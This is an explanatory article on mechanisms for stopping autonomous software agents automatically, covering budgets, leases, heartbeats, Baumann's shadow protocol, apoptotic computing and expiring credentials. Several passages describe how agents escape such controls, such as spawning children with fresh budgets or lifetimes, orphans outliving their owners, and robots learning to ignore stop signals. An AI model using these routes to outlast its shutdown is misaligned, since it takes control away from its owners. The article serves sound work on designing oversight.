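# Stopping autonomous software agents automatically: budgets, expiry, limits and deletion

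## What does it mean to stop a software agent without anyone deciding its case?

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and carries out its own actions over time, without step-by-step human instruction. In the 1990s researchers built mobile agents, programs that moved from one computer to another in search of information or a less busy machine. Today the word usually means a program built around a large language model. The program sends the model a description of its situation, gets back a proposed next step, carries it out and repeats, sometimes for months. Either kind of agent can keep running long after the person who started it has stopped paying attention. That person can check what it is doing and shut it down. Alternatively, people can set a rule in advance that stops the agent when its money runs out, its permission expires or it crosses a limit, whether or not anyone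 is watching.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent by four parts: a goal, a generator that works out what to do next, a memory that persists, and an interface to the outside world. He contrasts it with a process, which is an operating system's unit for a running program. A process executes steps that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent works out its course of action as it goes. This definition excludes language models that only answer prompts, and probably many of the 1990s agents too, since they followed fixed procedures. The exclusion matters little for stopping, because a fixed procedure running unattended on somebody else's machine also has to end somehow. Many automatic stops treat agents the way an operating system treats processes. Foster's complaint is that the system imposes limits on a process from outside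 and ends it when it exceeds them, and that nothing in the concept of a process represents what the program was trying to achieve or what its continued running was worth.

Suppose a small shop has an agent that compares suppliers' prices and reorders stock. The owner puts $100 into a prepaid account, and the server and language model together cost $5 a day. If costs stay level and no money comes in, the agent's runway (the time it can keep running on its current balance) is 100 / 5 = 20 days.

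### What keeps an agent running

Money is only one of the things that the shop's agent depends on, and taking away each of them does something different.

- Some computer has to execute the agent's process. Ending the process halts the agent at whatever step it had reached, though many servers run a supervising program that will start it again within seconds.
- The agent has stored state, such as its files, its records and its notes on earlier work. Without these it may still run, but badly: it could reorder the paper bags that it ordered yesterday.
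- Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. If a supplier revokes the agent's key, the agent can go on comparing prices but can't order from that supplier.
- Money or quota pays for everything else, usually with a delay. An empty account stops nothing until some provider checks it and refuses service.
- A language-model agent needs access to a model. When access goes, the program around the model may keep running and retrying, with nothing to propose its next step.
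- There may be copies of the agent on other machines, or sub-agents that it started to handle part of the work. Stopping the original need not stop them. Foster points out that child agents can outlive their parent and pursue goals of their own; an agent left running after the person, program or agent it worked for has gone is an orphan.

Credentials can also outlast the permission to use them. Foster separates capability, what an agent can do, from authority, what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) has allowed it to do. The shop owner can withdraw the agent's authority in a single sentence, but the agent's capability is unchanged if the supplier's key still works.

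It can even be unclear whether an agent is running. Foster gives the example of an agent that holds its state and waits for an occasion to act, using no processor time. A limit on processor seconds would never stop such an agent, but a limit on elapsed days would.

### A rule that takes effect by itself

"Non-judicial shutdown" here means stopping an agent by a rule fixed in advance, with no person, court or committee deciding that agent's case. It is not an established technical term. People chose the figure of $100 and wrote the code that refuses service at zero, but nobody weighs the agent's circumstances when the rule takes effect.

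Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, argues that software differs from other ways of regulating people partly because it is automated and immediate. Once a programmer has set it going, it makes decisions "mechanically, without further human intervention", and it blocks the forbidden act instead of punishing it afterwards. A balance check has both properties. On day 20 the agent's next request to the model fails, whether the agent was idle or halfway through an order.

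A rough test is whether two agents with identical readings on whatever the rule measures could be treated differently because one had a better reason to continue. If they could, somebody is deciding cases. The definition therefore excludes a kill switch that an employee presses, as well as products and legislative bills that give a person such a switch.

An automatic stop can still involve a decision about the agent. Suppose the owner sees $5 left in the account, considers how the agent has been doing, and chooses not to add more. The cut-off is automatic, but the owner has decided this agent's case and let the account run out to carry out that decision. This is resource starvation, and so is a lapse the owner never noticed, because the term covers both withholding what an agent needs and letting it run out. Only the unnoticed lapse is fully non-judicial.

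### The parallel in company law

Company law contains a similar division between closing a company by a court's decision and closing it through a registry. (This is an analogy only. The idea of stopping agents automatically did not come from it.)

In the US state of Maine, the Legislature's *Grounds for administrative dissolution* allows the Secretary of State, who keeps the company register, to start dissolving a corporation that has not paid its fees or penalties when due, has not delivered its annual report, or has no clerk in the state, among other grounds. An official can check most of these grounds against a file, though not whether someone knowingly filed false information. Under the Legislature's *Grounds for judicial dissolution*, by contrast, somebody has to establish a case in a proceeding. The Attorney General might have to show that the founders obtained the company's articles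 by fraud, or a shareholder might have to show that the directors are hopelessly deadlocked and the company is suffering for it, neither of which an official could settle by checking a file.

The registry warns a company before dissolving it. Under the Maine Legislature's *Procedure for and effect of administrative dissolution*, the Secretary of State sends a written notice, and the company then has 60 days to correct the problem. (The Massachusetts Legislature sets the period at 90 days.) If the company does nothing, the Secretary of State dissolves it. A dissolved company still exists in law, but in Maine it may do business only to wind up its affairs and notify people with claims against it.

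The Maine Legislature's *Reinstatement following administrative dissolution* also lets the company apply for reinstatement within six years if it states that the grounds for dissolution never existed or that it has removed them. Reinstatement takes effect from the date of dissolution, as if the dissolution had never happened. The Maine Legislature's *Late reinstatement of business corporation after administrative dissolution* allows reinstatement after six years, but the applicant must attest that no lawsuits are pending against the company and explain why it wants reinstatement.

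Delaware's procedure is closer to fully automatic than Maine's, which an official may begin and which requires an official to determine that a ground exists. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation's charter becomes void and its powers lapse if it fails for one year to pay its franchise tax (an annual charge on corporations). The Secretary of State must warn delinquent companies by 30 November that this will happen unless they pay by 1 March. The Secretary can grant more time for good cause, but no official has to decide to void the charter. The Governor, who proclaims the list of repealed charters each year, can restore the charter of a company listed by mistake.

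In Delaware partnership law, "nonjudicial" means "without a court", which is broader than "without anyone deciding". The Delaware Code's *Limited Partnerships* has a section headed "Nonjudicial dissolution", under which a partnership ends at a time, or on events, written into its own agreement. The same section also covers dissolution by a vote of the partners, who decide the firm's case when they vote. The next section provides for dissolution by a decree from the Court of Chancery when carrying on the business under the agreement is no longer reasonably practicable.

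Maine gives a company notice, time to pay, a winding up and a promise of reinstatement. A host that only checks the balance gives the shop's agent none of these. The host could add them all, but it would have to pay for them, which weakens the analogy. A company that is late with its fee costs the state very little in the meantime, while an agent that keeps running for 60 days after its money has gone costs its host 60 × $5 = $300, three times what the owner paid in.

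### What a host can do with an agent that uses too much

Programmers were arguing about the host's side of this in the 1990s. In April 1999 Franco Zambonelli, a mobile-agent researcher at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, wrote to a mailing list about controlling resources in the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs and on which many visiting agents ran. *Stopping Threads versus Denying Resources* (Zambonelli, 1999) listed four ways a host could respond if it measured consumption and found that one agent was taking too much.

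The host can terminate the agent. Zambonelli objected to this as a general solution because an agent that uses a lot of resources may be "simply huge" rather than malicious, and he thought destroying it would be cruel. A host that has accepted an agent should tell it in advance how much it may use, or let the agent or its owner decide to stop.

The host can deny the agent the resources, as Doug Lea, another participant, had proposed. The agent survives, but its programmer has to write code to handle every refusal. Zambonelli thought it even worse for the host to take back something the agent is already using.

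The third answer, which he called more elegant, is to pretend that the resources are unavailable. A host could give a visiting agent such low priority that the agent treats the site as overloaded and moves on. It could also let its service get worse, or, if an agent floods a database with queries, start answering every query with "NO MATCH". This spares the agent's programmer from writing the special code, but it works by giving the agent false information. That does little harm if the agent tries another site. It seems much worse if the shop's agent accepts "NO MATCH" as true and reports to the owner that no supplier sells paper bags.

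Finally, the host can charge agents. Zambonelli considered this the more general solution and planned to add pricing to his own system, a shared data store through which agents reached a site's resources. He also recognized that if an agent does not pay, the host has to fall back on one of the other three methods.

That admission is the most useful thing in the message, which is a mailing-list proposal from someone who described himself as quite new to the area and reports no trial of any of the four. A price determines when an agent is stopped, but not what stopping it involves. When the shop's agent runs out of money on day 20, its host may kill the process, refuse further requests or slow the service to a crawl. Pricing also doesn't resolve the worry about large but harmless agents, because an agent's spending is weak evidence of whether it was doing anything wrong.

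### Three families of automatic stop

Automatic stops differ in what they measure. A budget gives the agent a fixed amount of something to use up, such as dollars or processor time, and the agent stops when that amount is gone. A lease lets the agent run until a set time, when it stops unless somebody renews the lease. A heartbeat applies the same idea to a signal sent at regular intervals, and the agent stops when the signal fails to arrive. Limits and monitors stop an agent when some measurement crosses a line, for example when it spends too much in one day or contacts a system on a forbidden list.

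The choice matters most when something unexpected happens. Suppose the shop owner has forgotten about the agent, so nobody adds money or renews anything, and each rule operates alone.

| The agent's spending | $100 budget | Seven-day lease | Limit of $20 in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 a day, as planned | stops after 20 days | stops after 7 days | never stops |
| $1 a day, because it found a cheaper model | stops after 100 days | stops after 7 days | never stops |
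| $50 a day, because of a fault | stops after 2 days | stops after 7 days, having spent $350 | stops on the first day |

The budget caps the total loss but lets an agent that spends little run for months with nobody in charge. The lease stops a forgotten agent however much it spends, but it also stops a useful one whose owner is on holiday. The daily limit reacts fastest to the fault but does nothing about neglect. Each rule misses something that another catches, so a careful owner would probably use more than one.

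### Pausing, stopping and deleting

People use "shut down" for at least three different results. Pausing suspends the process and keeps its working memory, so the agent can later continue from the same point. If the host pauses the shop's agent on day 20 and the owner then adds $50, the agent resumes and has ten more days. Stopping ends the process. Whatever the agent held only in working memory is lost, but its program, saved files and keys may survive. If they do, the agent is dormant, meaning somebody can start it again. Explicit deletion deliberately removes a particular agent's program, its stored state or both.

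An empty account causes an agent to be paused or stopped, but does not by itself erase anything, just as a company that Maine has dissolved for unpaid fees still exists. Each action by the host also affects only one agent. If the shop's agent had started a sub-agent on another provider's server, under a separate account, the host could pause, stop or delete the first agent without affecting the second.

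## How does a fixed budget force an agent to stop?

Before Zambonelli proposed in 1999 that hosts charge visiting agents, the Californian company General Magic had already sold a system that did so. The system, Telescript, consisted of a programming language for mobile agents and an engine that ran them on each computer. Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998), in *D'Agents*, call it the first commercial mobile-agent system, though General Magic had withdrawn it from the market by then.

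### Telescript's permits

A Telescript agent carried permits, which were data setting out what it could do. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) justifies permits on the grounds that agents usually run unattended on servers, where their owners are less likely to notice misbehaviour than on their own machines. A permit could grant the right to execute a particular instruction, such as one that creates another agent. It could also cap the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it could use, which White calls its allowance.

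Of these three caps, only the allowance is a budget, because time passes whatever the agent does and the agent's size can shrink as well as grow. General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) defines the allowance in "teleclicks", a unit of charge, and lets the price of a service vary by place and by hour. For example, a site might charge 30 teleclicks for access to a resource, according to a summary that Johnson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *Info on Telescript*. The allowance therefore worked more like money than like a count of processor cycles. A permit could also leave any of the three amounts unlimited, so budgets were optional in the language.

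The engine refused to execute forbidden instructions but let the agent carry on, whereas it destroyed any agent that exceeded one of the quantitative limits. Destruction makes sense at least for the computation allowance, since an agent with no computation left can't run the code that would handle a refusal.

The Telescript engine followed fixed steps to destroy an agent. Suppose the shop's agent had been a Telescript agent and had run out of teleclicks inside a supplier's order book, halfway through adding an order. The engine would have thrown an exception, an error signal that interrupts running code, at each procedure the agent had in progress. The order book belonged to the supplier, so its own error handling could now run on the supplier's permit and remove the half-written entry. If the agent's own code caught the exception, the engine threw it again. Once none of the agent's code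 was running, the engine destroyed the agent. A permit could allow an agent to restart after other failures, but not after running out of teleclicks. These steps protected everyone the agent had been dealing with, but not the agent's own work. They also erased the agent, whereas the shop's empty prepaid account only stops it.

An agent could also set a gentler limit on itself by imposing a temporary permit for a particular stretch of code. If it exceeded that limit, the engine notified it. White presents this as a way for an agent to recover from its own programming mistakes, and General Magic suggests using it to hold resources back for an emergency. For example, an agent with 1,000 teleclicks might give its main task a temporary permit for 900. If a fault then sends the task into a loop, the engine interrupts it when it tries to use more than 900, and the agent still has 100 teleclicks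 to report to its owner or travel home. An agent would have this cleanup reserve only if its programmer had planned for it.

A Telescript permit was both a limit and a budget, in the sense Foster gave those terms three decades later. A limit kills a process that exceeds it, while a budget is something an agent must reason about as it works. The agent could read its permit at any time but couldn't raise its own limits, and the engine destroyed any agent that exceeded them. The permit also met Zambonelli's later demand that a host tell an agent in advance how much it may use.

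The agent's owner, the operator of the place it was visiting, and the operator of the wider network region could each assign it a permit. All three permits applied at once, and the engine enforced the lowest limit for each resource. If the owner allowed 1,000 teleclicks, the region 600 and the place an unlimited amount, the agent could use 600. When the agent moved, the restrictions of its next stop replaced those of the place and region it had left. An agent could request particular permits at its destination and was informed on arrival whether it had received less than it requested.

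An agent with the right to create other agents could give them only capabilities that it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them. Starting a child with 300 teleclicks used up 300 of the parent's own. The parent could give the child more later, but only from what it had left. According to the summary that Johnson forwarded, this kind of control was crucial to stopping agents from cloning themselves until the machine failed.

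The cap on lifetime seems to have lacked this protection. General Magic counts an agent's age from that agent's own construction, so an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 seconds could apparently create a child just before it expired, and the child would have a full 1,000 seconds of its own. The shared allowance would still have stopped the agent's descendants eventually, as long as the owner had set a finite one and each generation used some of it.

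### Baumann's energy concept

Joachim Baumann, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, used budgets to find abandoned agents. In most distributed systems, a program can tell whether its work is still wanted by checking on whatever requested it. Baumann (1997) explains in *A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems* that this doesn't work well for mobile agents. An agent might create a second agent, tell it to report to a third that doesn't exist yet, and then end. Somebody still needs the second agent's results, even though its creator is gone.

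His solution was to give each agent an amount of "energy" and deduct from it for every resource and service the agent uses. When the energy is gone, the system treats the agent as an orphan and removes it. The host can apply this test by checking the agent's own balance, without contacting anyone. But the test can remove an agent that its owner badly needs if the task turns out to be larger than expected, and it keeps an agent whose owner has vanished until the energy runs out.

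The host takes energy in two ways. It deducts a living cost at regular intervals, with a lower rate for agents that are asleep, and it charges for each service before providing it. If the agent can't afford a service, the host refuses that request and the agent survives for the moment. Because of the living cost, even Foster's waiting agent, which uses no processor time, would slowly starve. (His pseudocode removes an agent when its energy equals exactly zero. Anyone implementing it should also catch a balance that jumps from just above zero to just below.)

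When the balance falls below a threshold, the host signals the agent once. The agent's programmer has to decide how it responds. In Baumann's example, the agent sends its owner's computer a request for more energy and sleeps to make the remainder last. If it has 20 units left and sleeping uses one unit an hour, the owner's computer can be out of contact for up to 20 hours before the agent runs out and stops.

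Refills make the scheme less automatic. The budget isn't fixed if the owner's software grants every request, and the stop depends partly on human judgment if a person considers each one. Baumann treats refusing a refill as the way to get rid of an agent, but this is slow. An agent with 1,000 units that uses five an hour will run for another 200 hours after its owner has stopped wanting it, and the energy concept provides no way to reach it sooner. The same paper therefore combines energy with a method of tracing agents, and Baumann calls the combination the shadow protocol. He later covered the energy concept and the shadow protocol in a book, *Mobile Agents* (2000).

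Baumann also closed two loopholes. A malicious agent could create a child with a full supply of energy and have it sleep until the parent died. The child could then wake and do the same, so the line would never end. Like Telescript, Baumann required a child's energy to come out of its parent's. He also thought there had to be a limit on how much energy an agent could hold.

That maximum is inconvenient for an owner who rarely connects. Baumann imagines an owner who starts an application once a fortnight to collect what its agents have found. The owner must either start it more often just to send energy, or give the agents so much energy that the budget hardly constrains them. A tight budget therefore reduces one supposed advantage of mobile agents, which was that an owner could send them off and disconnect.

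He thought energy had an advantage over money because a dishonest host could spend an agent's stolen money but had no use for its stolen energy. He therefore concluded that the scheme created no new need for security. However, a hostile host could still drain a competitor's agent just to kill it.

### Budgets across many machines

An agent can use few resources on each machine but many in total. Gray and his colleagues at Dartmouth College, who built the D'Agents system, give the example of an agent that creates two children on different machines, each of which creates two more, and so on. The tenth generation of children alone has 2^10 = 1,024 agents.

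D'Agents limited what an agent could use within a group of machines under one administrator. Each agent carried a record of its maximum allowance and its use so far. Each machine updated the record, and the system terminated any agent that exceeded its allowance for the group. The limits covered processor time, elapsed time, the number of moves between machines, the number of child agents and the depth of the family tree. An agent began with a small allowance and had to request more from a resource manager, a program that applied the administrator's policy. An agent could also check its allowance and leave the group before running out, so the limit protected only the machines in that group.

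The record is useless between owners who don't trust each other. A machine receiving an agent can't tell whether the previous machine counted honestly, so Gray and colleagues conclude that it has to ignore the figures. (Telescript avoided the problem by assuming that every machine was trustworthy.) Gray and colleagues proposed electronic cash instead. An owner would give an agent part of a finite currency supply, and the agent would pay each machine for what it used and split its money with any children. When the agent and its children had spent everything, they would return to the home machine, which would either give them more or terminate them. The machines would then have to trust only the banks that managed the currency.

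In 1998 the Dartmouth group was still building the cash system and knew of little implementation work on similar plans elsewhere. The chapter therefore describes a working mechanism for machines with one administrator and a design for machines with different owners. It also describes a weakness in the working mechanism, which caps an agent's total processor time but not how fast the agent uses it. An agent in a tight loop could crowd out everyone else on a machine long before it reached its cap.

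### How many steps a budget allows

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, states the guarantee behind all these schemes as a theorem. If an agent starts with a budget R, each step uses at least c of it, and nobody refills it, the agent can take at most floor(R/c) steps, which is R/c rounded down to a whole number.

If every step costs at least c, an agent has spent at least N × c after N steps. It can't spend more than its starting balance, R, because the system allows a step only if the remaining balance covers the cost. So N × c ≤ R, and N is at most R/c, rounded down to a whole number. With R = 1,000 and c = 4, the agent can take at most 250 steps, or fewer if some of them cost more than 4. Banu also draws comparisons to cell biology, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

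It does depend on several assumptions:

- There are no free steps. An agent that can do something at no cost can do it forever.
- The costs have a minimum above zero. If the first step costs 500, the next 250, the next 125 and so on, every step costs something and yet the total never reaches 1,000.
- Nobody refills the budget, and the agent can't do so itself.
- The system checks the balance before each step and counts every cost correctly.

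The theorem also limits only the number of steps. One step could last a year if waiting uses none of the budget, and the first of the 250 steps could delete the shop's records.

The bound also applies to a family of agents that share one budget. Each step by any member uses at least 4 units of that budget, so the family can take at most 250 steps in total. Dividing the budget doesn't raise this limit. If a parent gives 600 units to a child and keeps 400, the child can take at most 150 steps and the parent at most 100.

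If each child gets a new budget of 1,000, the bound fails. An agent can take 249 steps and use its 250th to create a child, which does the same. No agent exceeds its budget and only one runs at a time, but the chain of agents can continue forever. This is the simplest form of Baumann's loophole. Limiting the number of descendants, as D'Agents did, restores a bound, though a looser one. If each agent may have two children and the tree may go three generations below the first agent, there can be at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 agents, taking at most 15 × 250 = 3,750 steps in total.

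### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that began operating in 2015, applies a fixed budget to every program, or smart contract, that it runs. Thousands of computers repeat each contract's work to check it, so a contract stuck in an endless loop would occupy them all. Ethereum therefore charges for computation in units called gas. Whoever submits a transaction sets its gas limit in advance, and nobody can add more while it is running. Every pass through a loop uses gas, so every transaction eventually finishes or runs out of gas and stops.

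If the gas runs out, Ethereum undoes all the changes the transaction had made to balances and stored data, including any payments made partway through. The sender still pays for the gas, and if the whole transaction has run out, they pay for the full limit. With a limit of 100,000 units and a price of 20 billionths of an ether per unit, running out costs the sender 0.002 ether. Without that charge, anyone could make the network do unlimited work for free by submitting transactions designed to fail.

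When one Ethereum contract calls another, the gas for the inner call comes out of the caller's gas. The caller has to keep at least one sixty-fourth of its remaining gas. If the inner call runs out, Ethereum undoes only that call's changes, and the caller can use the gas it kept to respond. This resembles Telescript's shared allowance combined with a small compulsory reserve for cleanup.

Running out of gas ends a transaction but not necessarily the agent that submitted it. A program outside Ethereum can submit another transaction as long as its account can pay. Ethereum can undo a transaction's changes only because they are all inside Ethereum. The shop's agent can't unsend an email to a supplier, so a budget that cuts it off may leave work unfinished.

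### Caps on language-model agents

Owners of language-model agents commonly cap the number of steps, the number of tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure and bill a model's work) or the amount of money spent. Token use can grow much faster than the number of steps, because many agent programs send the model the whole history of the task at each step. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens a step, the program sends 1,000 tokens at the first step and 50,000 at the fiftieth, for a total of 1,275,000. Over 100 steps the total is 5,050,000, so doubling the cap on steps roughly quadruples the text the owner may have to pay for.

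A spending cap works best when a program checks it before each call to the model. The program can count the tokens it is about to send and set a maximum length for the reply, then calculate the most the call could cost. If the balance doesn't cover that amount, the program doesn't make the call. Sub-agents that share a budget can still overspend if they check the balance at the same time. For example, if ten of them each find $5 and make a call that costs $4, they spend $40 from a $5 balance. The program can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of each call before making it and returning the unused part afterwards.

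An alert that arrives after the spending gives much weaker protection than a fixed budget. Suppose an agent spends $40 an hour on cloud servers, its owner has asked for an alert at $100, and the provider's billing figures run six hours behind. The agent reaches $100 after two and a half hours. The alert arrives six hours later, when the agent has spent another $240 and the total is $340. The alert doesn't stop the agent, so if the owner is asleep for another eight hours, the total reaches $660.

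At $40 an hour, the agent spends $240 before the first billing figures appear, so no alert threshold can keep the total under $100. The owner would have to reduce the billing delay to less than two and a half hours or hold the agent's spending below about $16 an hour.

A check before each call to the model also covers only the cost of those calls. In 2026 an agent scanning DN42, a volunteer-run network on which hobbyists practise internet routing, ran up a large cloud bill. A cap on tokens doesn't directly limit such a bill, because cloud providers charge separately for servers and may keep charging after the agent's last call to the model. To limit those costs in advance, an owner has to check the agent's requests for servers as well, or give each server a shutdown time.

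## How does an agent stop when its permission is not renewed?

A rented server normally runs until somebody tells it to stop, but one with a shutdown time stops unless somebody extends the time. It doesn't need to receive a stop message, so it shuts down on time even if the shop owner forgets about the agent, loses the password or can't reach the provider.

Stop messages often fail just when an owner needs them. The owner may not know which machine the agent is on, the network may be down, or the program that should act on the message may have frozen. An agent that runs until it is told to stop will keep running through these failures. If the agent instead needs its permission renewed to keep running, the same failures stop it, even if its owner wanted it to continue.

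### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed permissions that expire to keep copies of files up to date. A workstation that has copied a file from a central server needs to know whether its copy is still current, but checking before every use is slow. The server therefore grants the workstation a lease on the file for, say, ten seconds. Until the lease expires, nobody can change the original without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without checking. After that, it has to check again.

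Suppose someone wants to install a new version of a file while a workstation holds a lease on it. The server asks the workstation for approval. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change, without having to find out what went wrong.

Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, whose server sent workstations a message when a file changed. If the message didn't get through, a workstation could go on using an outdated copy until the next check, which happened every ten minutes.

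For files that many workstations used, Gray and Cheriton suggested that the server broadcast a lease renewal to all the workstations at regular intervals. To change a file, the server would leave it out of the next broadcast and wait for the existing leases to expire. The same method would work for agents. An owner with 1,000 agents on one-hour leases could stop renewing and know that an hour later none of them would have permission to run, even without a record of where they were.

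A holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. To prevent this, the holder should subtract from the lease the time the renewal took to arrive and a margin for clock error. If a server grants 70 seconds, the message takes one second and the clocks may differ by two, the holder can safely use the lease for 67 seconds. If the deductions exceed the lease, the holder has no usable time.

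Stopping an agent by letting its lease expire also depends on something enforcing the expiry. The workstations ran software that respected leases, and Gray and Cheriton's guarantees don't cover components that behave arbitrarily. An agent that checks its own lease might ignore the result because of a fault, so it is safer for the host to end the process or for outside services to refuse the agent's requests.

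### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer applies the same principle inside one machine. The timer, often a separate circuit, might count down from ten seconds, while a working program resets it every two seconds. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and restarts the machine. Engineers have long used watchdogs in devices that are hard to reach and restart by hand.

A watchdog would be more useful for stopping agents if it left the agent stopped instead of restarting it, and if its resets depended on something better than whether the program is still running. If a fault made the shop's agent order paper bags every minute, the agent could still reset an ordinary watchdog on time.

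A heartbeat usually travels over a network, most often from the program being monitored. Suppose the shop's agent sends a signal to a monitor every 20 seconds, and the monitor starts a replacement after three signals fail to arrive. This works well if the agent has crashed, but if only the connection has failed, two agents are now ordering stock. Adding a lease solves this, as long as the monitor waits for the first agent's permission to expire before it starts the second.

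The signals can also go from the owner's computer to the agent's host, which stops the agent when they stop arriving. A broken connection then stops the original agent as well.

### Baumann's shadow protocol

Under Baumann's energy concept, owners had to reconnect to refill their agents, and an unwanted agent ran until its energy was gone. His shadow protocol addresses both problems. *The Shadow Approach* (Baumann and Rothermel, 1998) describes a version in which the owner's application leaves a small record, called the shadow, as its delegate on a computer that stays connected, so the owner can switch off their own machine. The agents depend on the shadow for repeated grants of time.

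Suppose each grant lasts ten minutes and a host waits up to one minute for a reply.

1. The application creates the shadow and then its agents. The system ties every agent to the shadow, and the agents can't change this.
2. Wherever an agent is running, its host counts down the ten minutes.
3. At zero, the host sends a request to the shadow's computer and starts a one-minute timer. The agent can't move to another machine in the meantime.
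4. If the shadow still exists, its computer can send a new grant, and the countdown begins again.
5. If no grant arrives within the minute, the host treats the agent as an orphan and removes it.

The application stops all its agents by deleting the shadow. In the worst case, an agent that has just received a grant runs for another 10 + 1 = 11 minutes. Any agents it creates inherit only its remaining time. Each host can also cap the waiting time, so an agent can't set a very long one to keep running.

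The protocol also lets the application stop an agent before its time runs out. Each machine the agent leaves keeps a pointer to the agent's next location, so the application can follow the pointers and terminate the agent immediately. If a machine along the trail has failed, the agent still stops when its time runs out.

Baumann and Rothermel point out that a host can't tell a crashed computer from a broken network connection. If the shadow's computer doesn't respond after several attempts, the hosts remove agents that the owner may still want. They say the protocol handles short faults but not lasting ones, and they planned to study keeping copies of the shadow on several machines. In an extension that lets the shadow move around the network, they considered granting more time when the path to it breaks. This would double the worst case to two full grants, or 20 minutes in the example.

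Another weakness of the basic protocol is that it puts no time limit on the shadow. If an owner disappears without deleting the shadow, that record can keep renewing the agents. The shadow would need its own lease to stop this.

The Stuttgart researchers implemented the protocol in Mole, their mobile-agent system. In their paper, they calculated the worst-case delay but did not report how often the protocol stopped agents by mistake.

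### Apoptotic computing

Roy Sterritt of the University of Ulster and Mike Hinchey of NASA took the idea of stopping by default from biology. In apoptosis, or programmed cell death, a cell destroys itself in an orderly way unless it keeps receiving chemical signals that prevent this. Sterritt and Hinchey proposed in *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions* (2005) that software agents should work similarly.

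A heartbeat signal shows that a component is still running, a pulse signal shows how healthy it is, and a stay-alive signal authorizes an agent to continue. The stay-alive signal means that the agent is still operating in the right context and behaving acceptably. If it doesn't arrive, the agent destroys itself. A faulty agent can therefore keep sending a normal heartbeat and still lose its permission to continue.

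Sterritt and Hinchey illustrate the need for this with a story from an earlier paper by Michael Greenberg and colleagues. A university retired a server and, a few years later, gave its name to a new one. The new server then began to receive email, some of it three years old, that other machines had been holding for the old one. An agent with valid credentials and no malicious purpose could be delayed in the same way, then install an upgrade that had become obsolete years earlier, perhaps bringing down the network.

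Sterritt, in *Apoptotic Robotics*, prefers death by default to an order to self-destruct, because the order will never reach an agent carrying password updates that ends up on a hostile computer, and a robot that learns from experience might learn to ignore it. He calls death by default "strong" apoptotic computing and reliance on an order "weak", and he thinks much of the work described as apoptotic should have used the strong version.

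The argument about lost messages is convincing, but the one about learning is less so. A robot that could learn to ignore an order might also learn to ignore a missing signal, if its own software carries out the self-destruction. A hostile host could also copy the agent or stop its countdown. Death by default removes the need to deliver an order, but something outside the agent's control still has to enforce the shutdown.

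NASA's planned use was ANTS, a concept for a swarm of about 1,000 tiny spacecraft in the asteroid belt. Round-trip messages to Earth could take more than 40 minutes, so the swarm would have to manage itself. "Ruler" craft would coordinate "workers" that carried instruments. If a worker was damaged or its behaviour endangered the mission, a ruler would stop sending it the stay-alive signal and arrange for a replacement. The ruler's software would have to assess the worker without a person making the decision.

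People built much less of this than they proposed. In 2005, Sterritt and Hinchey wrote that the lack of an agreed standard for agent systems was preventing further practical development for general use. One student implemented stay-alive signals and self-destruction for a master's dissertation on how much memory different programming approaches needed. In *Achieving Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Autonomic and Apoptotic Computing*, Sterritt (2020) reports that the NASA work led to 16 patents. The patents don't show how well the idea works. He also reports that his group had begun research on using programmed death to stop small satellites from becoming space debris, but he still describes ANTS as a concept mission.

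Sterritt also concedes that people rarely want an entire system to destroy itself. In his robotics paper, he suggests putting an agent to sleep in less serious cases, which makes a mistaken stop easier to reverse.

### How long should a lease be?

Suppose the shop's agent has a 70-second lease, and its host tries to renew it every 20 seconds. If the attempts 20, 40 and 60 seconds after the last successful renewal all fail, the lease expires at 70 seconds.

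If the owner withdraws permission immediately after a renewal, the agent can run for another 70 seconds. If the owner withdraws it just before the next renewal, the agent has only 50 seconds left. (These figures leave out message delays and clock error.)

Suppose the owner wants the agent to continue, but each renewal has an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance that three attempts in a row all fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At one attempt every 20 seconds, the host makes 4,320 attempts a day, so it will stop a healthy agent about 4,320 / 1,000,000 = 0.0043 times a day, or once in about 230 days. An owner with one agent might never notice, but an owner with 1,000 agents would have about four false stops a day.

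The length of the lease changes both risks:

| Lease, renewed every 20 seconds | Failures in a row that stop an agent | Longest overrun | False stops a day across 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 2 | 50 seconds | about 430 |
| 70 seconds | 3 | 70 seconds | about 4 |
| 90 seconds | 4 | 90 seconds | about 0.04 |

On these assumptions, an extra 20 seconds makes false stops 100 times rarer. More frequent renewals would also help. With a renewal every ten seconds, a host would have to fail to renew six times in a row before a 70-second lease ran out. With 1,000 agents, the server would then have to answer 100 requests a second instead of 50.

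Frequent renewals can add little traffic. Gray and Cheriton estimated that ten-second leases on their file server would produce only about 4.5% more total traffic than leases that never expired. But their workstations renewed a lease only when they needed the file, whereas an agent that must stay running has to keep renewing.

The table is too optimistic, because failures usually aren't independent. If all 1,000 agents depend on one renewal server, an outage shorter than 40 seconds stops none of them, since each agent misses at most two renewals. A 60-second outage makes every agent miss three, and all 1,000 stop. That is almost eight times the number of false stops that independent failures would cause in a month, which is about 130.

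A second renewal server would help if it didn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Otherwise the owner needs leases longer than any outage they want the agents to survive. Leases that can outlast a one-hour outage also let an unwanted agent run for more than an hour. That might be acceptable for an agent that compares paper-bag prices, but not for one that can move money.

### Credentials that expire

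Short-lived credentials are common. A cloud provider can issue an agent a digital key that works for, say, one hour. The key contains its expiry time and a digital signature, so a service can reject an old key without checking a list of cancelled ones. Before the hour ends, the agent's software requests another key, and the provider refuses if the owner has withdrawn permission.

This narrows the gap that Foster describes between what an agent is permitted to do and what it is able to do. With a one-hour key, the agent normally loses access within an hour of the provider's first refusal. But any servers it has already rented can keep costing money, as with a cap on tokens.

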